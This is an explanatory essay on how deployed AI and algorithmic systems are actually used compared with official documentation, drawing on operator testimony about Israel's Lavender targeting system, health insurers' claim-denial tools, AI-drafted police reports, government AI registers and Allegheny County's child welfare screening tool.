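# Operator testimony as evidence of how deployed AI is really used

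## What the documents say and what operators see

Operator testimony is an account by someone who works with an AI or algorithmic system of how an organisation uses it. They may give it to a journalist, a researcher, an inquiry, a court, a regulator or their own employer. An operator is anyone who uses such a system in daily work or whose work it directs, such as an intelligence officer who checks the targets it suggests, a caseworker who sees a risk score on the screen, or a content moderator who clears a queue sorted by software. People who build, sell or buy the system are not operators.

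Operators' accounts matter because they often differ from the official description. Documented use is the use described in policies, contracts, manuals, public registers and official statements. Actual use is what people do with the system, including the steps they skip, add or hide. Governments have published much more documentation since 2020, but most of it comes from the agencies that run the systems and gets little outside checking.

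Some of the systems are not AI. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income, was simple automation. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) classed about 10% of the tools on the UK's public register as rule-based. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for the US Congress, checked two cybersecurity entries in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory and found that one was not AI.

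### Who can see what

The supplier is the company that builds or sells the system, and it knows the design and the test results. The deployer is the agency or company that puts the system into use. Its managers see budgets, contracts and monthly totals, but they do not always know that they have bought AI. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, pays a company called ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS, reports that agency officials said they had been unaware that ID.me used AI to do this. In Gizmodo's *Federal agencies lack critical information about some of their riskiest AI systems*, a former White House adviser described even getting agencies to answer questions about their proprietary systems as monumental work.

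Operators see individual cases closely. They know how long a check takes, which mistakes recur, what a supervisor praises and what colleagues do when the output looks wrong. They usually do not know the system's overall error rate or what later happened to the person each case concerned.

US Citizenship and Immigration Services uses a tool called Asylum Text Analytics to flag asylum applications for extra scrutiny. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports, based on records released in litigation, that the agency does not tell applicants when their applications are flagged, and that officers need special authorisation to raise an AI-derived finding in an interview. The officer may therefore be the only person at the interview who knows about the flag.

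### The documents and their authors

The largest public record is the set of AI use case inventories that US federal agencies publish each year. An executive order first required them in December 2020, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the questions, and each agency writes its own answers. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies file nothing, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. An agency can certify twenty everyday uses in bulk, such as drafting documents or generating code. It may also withhold an entry from the public where disclosure law allows, but not to hide errors or avoid embarrassment.

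The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 use cases. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise over 2024 at 69%, and Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts it at 105%. The percentages differ because Government Executive used an early count of 1,757 for 2024, which later rose to 2,133, as FedScoop reported. Neither percentage measures growth in use alone. NASA, which had started to report research projects, went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that actual use had not changed much.

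Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) criticizes the entries for typically describing a tool in one sentence, without the context a reader would need to understand how staff use it. Agencies must give more detail on "high-impact" uses, where the output is the principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. There were 445 of these in 2025. For each one in full deployment, OMB asks nine further questions, covering testing, monitoring, appeals and operator training, among other things. It does not ask how long a reviewer spends on a case or how often operators override the system's recommendations. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact entries lacked some of the required information.

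Another weakness of the "principal basis" test is that the right answer depends on what operators do with a score. If caseworkers accept nearly every score, the scores are the principal basis for their decisions, whatever the agency wrote in the inventory. Agencies presumed that 110 use cases were high-impact and then ruled them out of that category, and Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that many relied on this test to do so.

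Agencies leave some AI systems off their public inventories. In December 2024 the IRS had 107 use cases in its internal inventory and published 49. Much of that gap is lawful, since agencies may withhold sensitive uses and research. GAO also found that the internal inventory omitted AI tools for building criminal cases, partly because the staff responsible did not think the rules covered contracted tools. Mackler gives a similar ratio for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which had roughly 42 tools in operation in May 2024, of which 23 were public. The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns* (2026).

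Other tools are listed, but their entries are wrong. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department revised the entry in July and gave a start date of June 2025. Any officer who had used the tool in an interview already knew it was in use. In the same revision, the border agency stopped classifying a mobile identity tool for travellers as high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted the risk answers it had published.

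GAO concluded in February 2026 that DHS's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the department and ICE have missed even the administration's minimal standards. The example of the translation tool suggests that an agency can answer every question and still misinform the reader.

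The UK counterpart is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that public bodies complete and publish. It has been mandatory for central government since February 2024 but is only recommended for other public bodies. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. It does not cover a civil servant's ad hoc use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings.

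The register started small but has grown quickly. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, and Das and Guha's *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) counted 133 in mid-2026. Departments met a target to publish every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, but the target left out their associated public bodies.

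Nobody outside the publishing body verifies an ATRS record, and Pi and colleagues found no penalty for a missing or outdated one. Their example is a tool that two English police forces developed to grade the risk of future domestic abuse. In 2022 the forces published a detailed record that listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had not added the assessment. They had also put the tool on hold, but readers could learn this only from other sources.

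Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from registers covering 72 countries. Only the US inventory had a field for appeals, and only the US and France asked about external evaluation. The US also asked for more information than most, but agencies completed an average of only 54.9% of the available fields. These counts depend on coding choices. Das and Guha found a field for risks only in the US and Dutch registers, while Pi and colleagues describe risk-mitigation entries in the UK records.

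Besides the registers, there are three other kinds of document. The first is the impact assessment, in which deployers predict harms and set out safeguards. Deployers are supposed to write it before launch, when they can describe only intended use, but sometimes it comes late. Mackler reports that the asylum tool went nationwide before the agency had approved the privacy assessment that a 2002 law requires.

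Contracts between suppliers and deployers specify results more than methods. IRS procurement officials told GAO that contract documents might not mention AI, because buyers describe the outcome they want. This matters because, according to Brookings, contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed systems whose developers agencies disclosed.

Usage policies and manuals set rules, but they are not evidence that anyone follows them. A supplier's policy lists what customers may not do with the product, and a deployer's policy or manual specifies when staff should consult the system and who must approve the result.

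### Three older ideas about rules and practice

Researchers had studied this kind of gap long before AI registers existed. The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel popularised the distinction between work as imagined, what managers and rule-writers suppose happens, and work as done, what people do with the time, tools and staffing they have. The distinction partly defends workers. Procedures never fit every situation, so people adjust, which usually makes the work succeed but occasionally makes it fail. On this view, departing from the manual is normal, and an investigator has to ask the purpose of a departure before calling it misuse.

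The American political scientist Michael Lipsky made a related argument about government in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Police officers, teachers and welfare workers have too many cases and considerable discretion. They cope by rationing their time, sorting people into types and inventing shortcuts, and these routines become the policy that the public experiences. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis objected in 2002 that computer systems were shifting this discretion from front-line staff to software designers. Operators are well placed to report how far that has happened in a given office.

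Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves, has the opposite effect. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task. Students with an imperfect automated aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students with no aid. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training does not reliably prevent it. If that is right, an agency's "yes" to OMB's question about operator training is weak evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

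Lipsky's work suggests that staff will bend the system to fit their caseload, while the automation research suggests they will defer to the system. A heavy workload encourages both, and it is hard to tell from a written procedure which is happening.

### Four kinds of departure

Actual use departs from documented use in four main ways:

- Review is nominal. A person checks the output, but too quickly or shallowly to change the outcome, as Israeli intelligence officers said of Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. Staffing can make this hard to avoid: a US Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts, as reported by Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.
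- Operators override the system or work around it, for instance by adjusting an input until the result matches their own judgement.
- Human labour passes for automation, when paid workers do out of sight what a company presents as the work of software.
- The system serves a purpose that nobody declared, as when an agency adopts a tool for one task and its staff also use it for another that appears in no policy or register.

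### Testimony beside other evidence

Each source of evidence about actual use has its own blind spots.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operator testimony | Unwritten practice, the reasons for it, pressure from managers | How common the practice is; events out of the witness's sight; the effects of memory or grievance |
| System logs | Time per case, override rates, who opened which file | Why an operator agreed; work outside the system; whatever the designers chose not to record |
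| Audits | How internal papers and interviews compare with the rules | Changes since the audit; matters beyond the auditors' remit |
| Records requests | Internal documents the deployer did not plan to publish | Withheld material; whether staff followed the documents |
| Outcome data | Who bore the errors, and how often | Which step, human or automated, caused them |

Testimony is strongest when an independent source corroborates it. If a reviewer describes spending seconds on each case, timestamps can confirm it, but a colleague who heard the story from that reviewer adds no support. Documents can also depend on testimony. GAO's auditors looked for missing IRS tools partly by interviewing the officials responsible for them.

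Operator testimony can also be more current than the documents. An operator can report a practice in the week it starts, while the IRS audit ran from April 2024 to March 2026, and the ICE figures that Mackler published in August 2026 date from May 2024.

Operators are also sometimes the only witnesses to a near miss, meaning an error or unsafe practice that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses do not appear in outcome data, and a log may show only an ordinary correction. Whether an operator reports one depends partly on how risky it is to speak up. The law forbids retaliation for some reports of wrongdoing, known as protected disclosures, but a report of a dangerous shortcut that breaks no rule may not qualify.

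## Human review that exists mainly on paper

The most detailed testimony about nominal human review comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023 and worked directly with AI that proposed people for assassination. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, reports their accounts and identifies several of them by a single initial. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has a copy of most of the report.

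### What the officers said about Lavender

The officers said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, call the method positive-unlabelled learning. The only labelled examples are confirmed militants, and the software scores everyone else by how closely their data resemble those examples. Woodcock and Rehak rely partly on the +972 reporting, so their explanation does not independently confirm the officers' account.

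A score identifies someone as a militant only after somebody chooses a threshold. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. B., a senior officer, called that the peak and said the number changed constantly with the threshold. On days when his unit ran short of targets, it lowered the threshold, and the system then marked more police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers, which made such mistakes more likely.

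According to the officers, the army began to rely on these lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about the person's link to Hamas in 90% of cases. After that, officers no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence or ask why the system had marked someone. For junior militants, they only checked that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. B. said he spent "20 seconds" on each target at this stage, reviewed dozens a day, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

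That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not the error B. described as the most common, in which a militant had given his phone to another man, such as a son or brother.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. But the rate applies only to the threshold used when staff drew the sample, and a lower threshold would normally add weaker matches. The sample also had only 300 names, so chance alone could move the result by about three percentage points either way.

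The officers did not agree on everything. One said up to 20 civilian deaths were permitted per junior militant, and another said up to 15. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came two weeks into the war. Not all of the officers were critical. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, and another officer argued that junior targets did not justify an analyst's time. These disagreements don't suggest a rehearsed story, though how far to trust anonymous accounts is a larger question.

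### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the report. In a statement to the Guardian, which had also received the officers' accounts, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about militants and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The IDF (2024) described the steps in a longer statement, published that June and last updated in October 2026. A trained analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians. Under these rules, a person's presence in Lavender can never be the sole basis for an attack.

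The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both say that Lavender exists, that it combines several kinds of intelligence about suspected militants, and that its output comes early in a longer process. Both also say that a person stands between the output and the bomb. B. said that a strike still depended on an estimate of civilian harm. The disputes are narrower:

| Question | The officers | The IDF |
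|---|---|---|
| What Lavender produces | A rating of how likely each person is to be a militant | Cross-referenced intelligence, with no prediction |
| What the analyst checks | For junior targets, only that the person is male | Whether each target meets the legal definition |
| Whether a Lavender entry is enough | In practice yes, after the sample check | No |
| Expected civilian deaths | A fixed limit for each junior militant | A separate assessment for each strike |

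In *Expedient or Reckless*, Elliott suggests that both accounts could be largely true, since the IDF describes what the tools are for and what its procedures require, while the officers describe what people did in the first weeks of the war. He also points out that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20 seconds. I think his explanation is the most plausible reading of the second and third rows of the table, because "Analysts must conduct independent examinations" describes documented use.

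Elliott's reading does not fit the first row. In 2023 the head of the data science and AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University. Abraham reports, from footage and slides, that the speaker described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He stressed that people made the final decisions. His description of the system is hard to reconcile with the IDF's statement to the Guardian that it has no AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

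### Evidence since April 2024

Other witnesses have supported parts of the story. Sophia Goodfriend interviewed intelligence veterans for the London Review of Books in 2024, and her sources confirmed that the army used Lavender widely. A reservist she calls David said that his surveillance unit became a targeting unit when the war began and "lowered their standards" to show success. However, Goodfriend takes the 20-second figure from what whistleblowers had told other reporters. She also describes it as the time commanders had to approve a bombing, whereas B. meant his own check of a target's sex.

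The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Its reporters had reviewed military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The reporting supports the officers' testimony about civilian casualties, but it does not show how long anyone spent reviewing a name.

In September 2026 a documentary called *NAZA*, after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, brought more testimony. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that the officers described an AI-assisted system that found targets using data from thousands of hacked phones. Abraham and Szor had already published some of this testimony in earlier investigations,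 so the 24 may include some of the original six, and the total may be fewer than 30 witnesses.

The IDF replied the next day that nobody could verify whether the interviewees had served. Three weeks later it objected more specifically that they mostly knew the "limited, initial stages" of intelligence work and were guessing about the rest (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). That objection is fair when an intelligence officer explains why a commander approved a strike, but it is much weaker against B.'s central claim, because checking the target's identity is part of the intelligence stage.

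The same reply denied that IDF directives had ever granted "automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* (2026) describes the position slightly differently, reporting that when the army sets a formula for acceptable civilian deaths, it never intends the formula to produce automatic approval. On that account, the army did set such numbers, and the dispute is about whether officers treated them as permission.

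Elliott calculates from the army's own announcements that it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and doubts that its lawyers could have reviewed them properly. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that the law does not require a lawyer to review every file. Ben Daniel's opinion piece *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) cites the army's later count of 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 18 an hour. These figures are weaker corroboration than they appear, because many of the targets were buildings, the first 100 hours came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, and a strike rate is of little use unless we know how many people were reviewing.

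At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. At 30 minutes each, they take 18,500 hours, which is 90 times as long. Yet a hundred analysts on 12-hour shifts could do the longer reviews in about 15 days, and Goodfriend puts Unit 8200 at several thousand people, so the size of the list did not by itself make careful review impossible. B.'s routine supports this, since 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes a day. These calculations are illustrative, because the 20 seconds is one officer's figure for one step with junior targets and cannot be applied to every case. Only the army's logs could show how long reviews typically took.

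### Health insurers: two claims with different support

In one American case, reporters obtained the equivalent of those logs. Cigna, a health insurer, sorts claims with a system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"). This simple automation compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. When the codes do not match, a company doctor signs the denial.

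Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica in 2023 that they signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One said it took ten seconds to do 50. Internal records obtained by ProPublica showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Many of the claims probably got no individual look at all, so the average isn't the time a doctor spent on each one. The evidence on Lavender lacks this combination of testimony about the practice and internal records of its scale.

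Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment, involves no AI, and applies only after treatment, so it never blocks care. Even if true, these points don't answer the complaint about review. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed parts of a class action over PxDx but let others proceed, including the argument that Cigna had broken the terms of plans under which a medical director decides what is medically necessary.

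The case against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient leaving hospital will need by comparing them with past patients. Former employees told the health news outlet STAT in 2023 that managers expected them to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. STAT also had internal documents that supported their account. The reviewers may have spent plenty of time on each case, but their review was nominal because they had almost no room to depart from the tool's estimate.

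UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict is a guide for families and care providers and does not make coverage decisions, and that doctors issue denials under Medicare's rules. Patients' families sued in November 2023, alleging that the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is much less reliable than Cigna's 1.2 seconds. It is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be far lower.

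A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase fits the employees' account, but it does not isolate the tool's effect. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the families' seven claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. In both this case and the Cigna case, the courts considered whether the claims were legally sound, not whether the allegations were true.

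### Police reports

Police software raises a similar worry, though the evidence is thinner. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that uses a language model to draft police reports from the cameras' audio. The officer is supposed to correct the draft. Axon offers departments some safeguards, including one that inserts nonsense into the text to catch officers who have not read it.

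Stanley (2025), in *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers*, writes that these safeguards "often aren't being used". He works for the American Civil Liberties Union, which opposes AI-written police reports, and he bases the claim on the group's own white paper. The claim is about how departments set up the product and is not testimony from officers who skipped the check. An officer may still read a draft carefully with every safeguard switched off.

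The obvious test would be to compare the AI's draft with the report the officer filed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft, which makes that comparison impossible. A California law in force since January 2026 requires police to keep it. In a randomised trial at a New Hampshire police department, Ian Adams and colleagues (2024) found that Draft One did not make report writing faster. This is mild evidence against the critics, because officers who simply submitted whatever the software wrote would probably have saved a lot of time. But the trial covered only one department, and officers in a trial may take more care than usual.

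### Why reviewers stop reviewing

High case volume is the most visible cause of cursory review, but the Lavender arithmetic suggests that it is rarely the only one. Managers decide how many people review cases and how their work is judged. B. said superiors shouted at his unit to bring more targets. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, told ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in 2024 that the company tracked doctors' speed on a dashboard, and that denying cases was the quickest way to meet the numbers. Cigna disputed that it rewards haste. Stanley compares the pressure AI brings to a factory speed-up, in which managers demand a faster pace but still tell workers to be careful.

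Reviewers also have little personal incentive to check outputs properly. Suppose a fraction *p* of outputs is wrong, a proper check takes the reviewer *c* in time and trouble, and missing an error means a loss of *L* for the reviewer. A self-interested reviewer checks only if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Harm to the person affected by the decision doesn't enter the formula unless somebody makes the reviewer feel it. An analyst may never learn that a dead man was a civilian, and a Cigna doctor hears about a bad denial only if the patient appeals. So *L* stays close to zero, while every case takes *c* to check. Most people are not this self-interested, but they face the same pressure to skip checks.

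Raising *L* does not fully solve the problem. A police officer who signs a false report can face cross-examination over it, but Stanley still expects many officers to skip the check because the software is right often enough to make them complacent. Laboratory work supports him. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target object, the searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Errors similarly become rarer as a system improves, which makes the remaining ones harder for a human to spot.

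### Do oversight rules make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that neither better implementation nor a better rule could fix these failures. He surveyed 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight, compared them with the research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Worse, the policies give flawed systems legitimacy. An agency can adopt a tool that it could not otherwise defend, point to the human who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

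The IDF, UnitedHealth and Axon all defend their systems partly by saying that a person makes the decisions. If that person's review is nominal, this defence falsely reassures the public, who might have been better off knowing that the system ran unchecked.

I think the best reply is that a rule requiring human judgement gives people something to enforce. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case can sue over 1.2-second reviews because their plans promised a doctor's decision. Without that promise, fully automatic denial might have been lawful and nobody would have had a claim. European courts have used oversight rules in the same way. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means, and in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court held that the restriction still applied to Uber when the human part in dismissing drivers was little more than symbolic.

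I find this reply persuasive, but it depends on someone finding out what the reviewers did. In the Cigna case, that took leaked records and former doctors willing to talk. Where neither is available, Green's criticism holds. He wants agencies to show that the planned oversight works before they deploy a system, and to submit that evidence to public review. He does not propose removing people from decisions.

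A deployer can produce some of that evidence by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does this by projecting fake images of weapons onto X-ray screens. The nonsense sentences Axon inserts are a crude version of the same test, though a reviewer who spots an absurd sentence may still miss a plausible false one.

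## Caseworkers who override, work around or object to a system

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania once ran a test of this kind by accident. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to "screen in", or send for investigation. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a statistical model trained on past cases. It uses county records, such as earlier reports, court cases and jail stays, to give each report a score from 1 to 20. In the first version, a high score meant that the child was likely to be reported again, or to enter foster care, within two years. A call screener recommends what to do and a supervisor decides. When the foster care score reached 18, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory" screen-in, but a supervisor could still override that label.

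For about the first year and a half, a fault set some of the model's inputs to zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice.

Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the rest. If they had simply followed the displayed scores, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not it was correct. They also seem to have chosen well. After investigation, the county opened a case for more than half of the reports whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others.

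Staff were less good at resisting false alarms. They screened in 57% of the reports that the tool flagged as mandatory only because of the fault, just nine points below the 66% rate for all reports flagged as mandatory. Some of the wrongly flagged families would have scored fairly high anyway, so not every one of those investigations was a mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the underlying records, which held the correct information, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. Staff hired later might do worse. In a follow-up under the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) controlled for the month, the type of allegation and the individual screener. They found a slight automation bias in cases where screening out needed a supervisor's approval, though staff still overrode most of the wrong recommendations. They also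 warn that the fault depended partly on the family's history, so staff may have been reacting to that history rather than noticing a bad score.

### Racial disparity with and without staff discretion

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the decisions county staff made between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of letting the tool decide alone, under which every child who scored 15 or more would be investigated. Their data had 51,750 entries, one for each child in each report. The tool alone would have screened in 71% of Black children and 51% of white children. Staff using the tool screened in 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 20.

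Two days before the conference where the original paper appeared, the county sent the researchers a new dataset. County employees had warned them that the old one contained errors in children's ID numbers. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated every calculation on the new dataset's 35,697 entries.

| Measure | Cheng and colleagues | Stapleton and colleagues, new data |
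|---|---|---|
| Black-white gap, tool alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Black-white gap, staff with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Black-white gap, staff before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Accuracy, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, staff with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The main finding held, since staff still reduced the tool's disparity by about 11 points. The finding that the tool was more accurate than staff reversed, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which was more accurate. The apparent fall in the gap after the tool arrived also shrank, from 2.3 points to 0.7. Logs can be used to correct operators' accounts, but these logs contained errors that went unnoticed until people who worked with the data every day found them.

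The more recent *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares the tool with the practice it replaced. It examined 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that the gap in screening rates fell by 3.3 points, from about 11, after the county introduced the tool. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped write the 2017 report on the tool's development, so they have a stake in the result. Fogliato and colleagues, using data from a shorter period, found no significant change.

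These results are compatible. Staff decisions made with the tool can show smaller racial disparities than the tool would produce alone, and also smaller ones than staff produced without it. But Rittenhouse and colleagues found the reduction that came with the tool mainly among high-scoring reports, where it recommends investigation by default and staff have the least freedom. This complicates the view that fair-minded caseworkers correct a biased tool. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool elsewhere, also found that showing staff the scores reduced racial disparities, in that case in investigations of low-risk children.

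### What the screeners said and what they did

None of these figures show why someone disagreed with a score. In July 2021 the research group that did the disparity study visited the hotline office and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman et al., 2022) gives the fullest account of the visits.

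The screeners described information the model did not have. In one case the score seemed high because of a father's record, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In other cases, separated parents had repeatedly reported each other, and each report could push the score up. This supports the guess by De-Arteaga and colleagues that staff had been checking scores against other sources.

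The model also predicted events over two years, while most staff wanted to know whether a child was safe now. One supervisor pointed out that a second report might have nothing to do with the first. If staff and the model are predicting different things, a low accuracy score for staff doesn't show that they are bad at their job.

The interviews explain the racial gap less well. Several staff said they paid no attention to race, while five screeners said they considered it to allow for biased reporting. In the records, staff departed from the tool in both directions for both groups, which doesn't look like a deliberate effort to balance the totals. Timing is also a problem, because four of the nine screeners had held their job for three years or less and so had started after the period the records cover.

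Their review was more than nominal, unlike Lavender's. The researchers watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, about six minutes each, on files that a screener had already prepared. The supervisors may have taken more care because a researcher was sitting beside them, but they still spent minutes on each decision, whereas Lavender's reviewers spent seconds.

Staff felt pressure to agree with the tool. An analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings, and some staff believed there was an unspoken limit. One said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some admitted to screening in families against their own judgement. A worker whose agreement appears in the log may therefore have been protecting their own position, and only that worker can confirm it.

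The researchers' observations contradicted the staff's accounts on at least one point. A screener said the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch a report from "screen out" to "screen in" after seeing a high score. The screener said "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the mandatory level. The screener probably wasn't lying, because people often misjudge what influences them. Questions about influence are harder to answer accurately than questions about what happened on a particular call.

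Kawakami and colleagues also compared what staff believed about the model with its published documentation. Staff were broadly right that repeated reports and young victims raised the score. They also thought that adding more people to a report raised the score. Adding parents or alleged perpetrators did raise it, but adding children lowered it. Some staff still thought the model counted welfare benefits, which it had stopped doing in 2018. Operators may therefore be wrong about why a system behaves as it does, even when they describe its behaviour well.

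The county had published these details online but deliberately told its own staff little, because it feared they would manipulate the inputs. So the staff experimented, betting on scores before running the tool and running it with and without a particular relative to see what changed. One staff member was reluctant to "go super crazy on allegations" when entering data that might raise a score unfairly, which is a mild form of the manipulation the county had feared.

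Supervisors who overrode a mandatory screen-in had to write down why. These reasons were partly meant as feedback on the tool, but staff said that any replies they got mostly explained why the score was right. Some gave up commenting. Several said they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to, so a falling override rate could mean that the model had improved or that its users had stopped objecting.

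### Assessment scores in Wisconsin

Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) found that some staff at a Wisconsin child welfare agency shaped the scores from the tools they used. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, the researchers spent eight months at the agency, attended 55 meetings and conducted 20 interviews. The agency served about 900 families and 1,300 children. The four tools, which staff used every day, covered children's needs, trauma, the risk of sex trafficking, and progress towards a permanent home.

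Most of these were scored questionnaires, not what a reader would now call AI. One of them, Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS), began as a way to describe what a child needed, but the agency also used it to set payments to foster parents. This gave caseworkers a reason to score a child's needs higher if they feared that the foster family would give up the child without more support, and some did. Lipsky describes street-level bureaucrats behaving in much the same way. The caseworkers' motive may have been good, but the database then held scores that reflected a negotiation over money as well as the child's condition, and anyone who later trained a model on them would have had no way to tell.

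Many caseworkers did not think of the tools as algorithms. They saw forms to complete but not the calculation. An auditor who asked whether they used AI or algorithms might therefore have heard an honest "no". Asking which forms produce a score and what happens when the score is high would work better.

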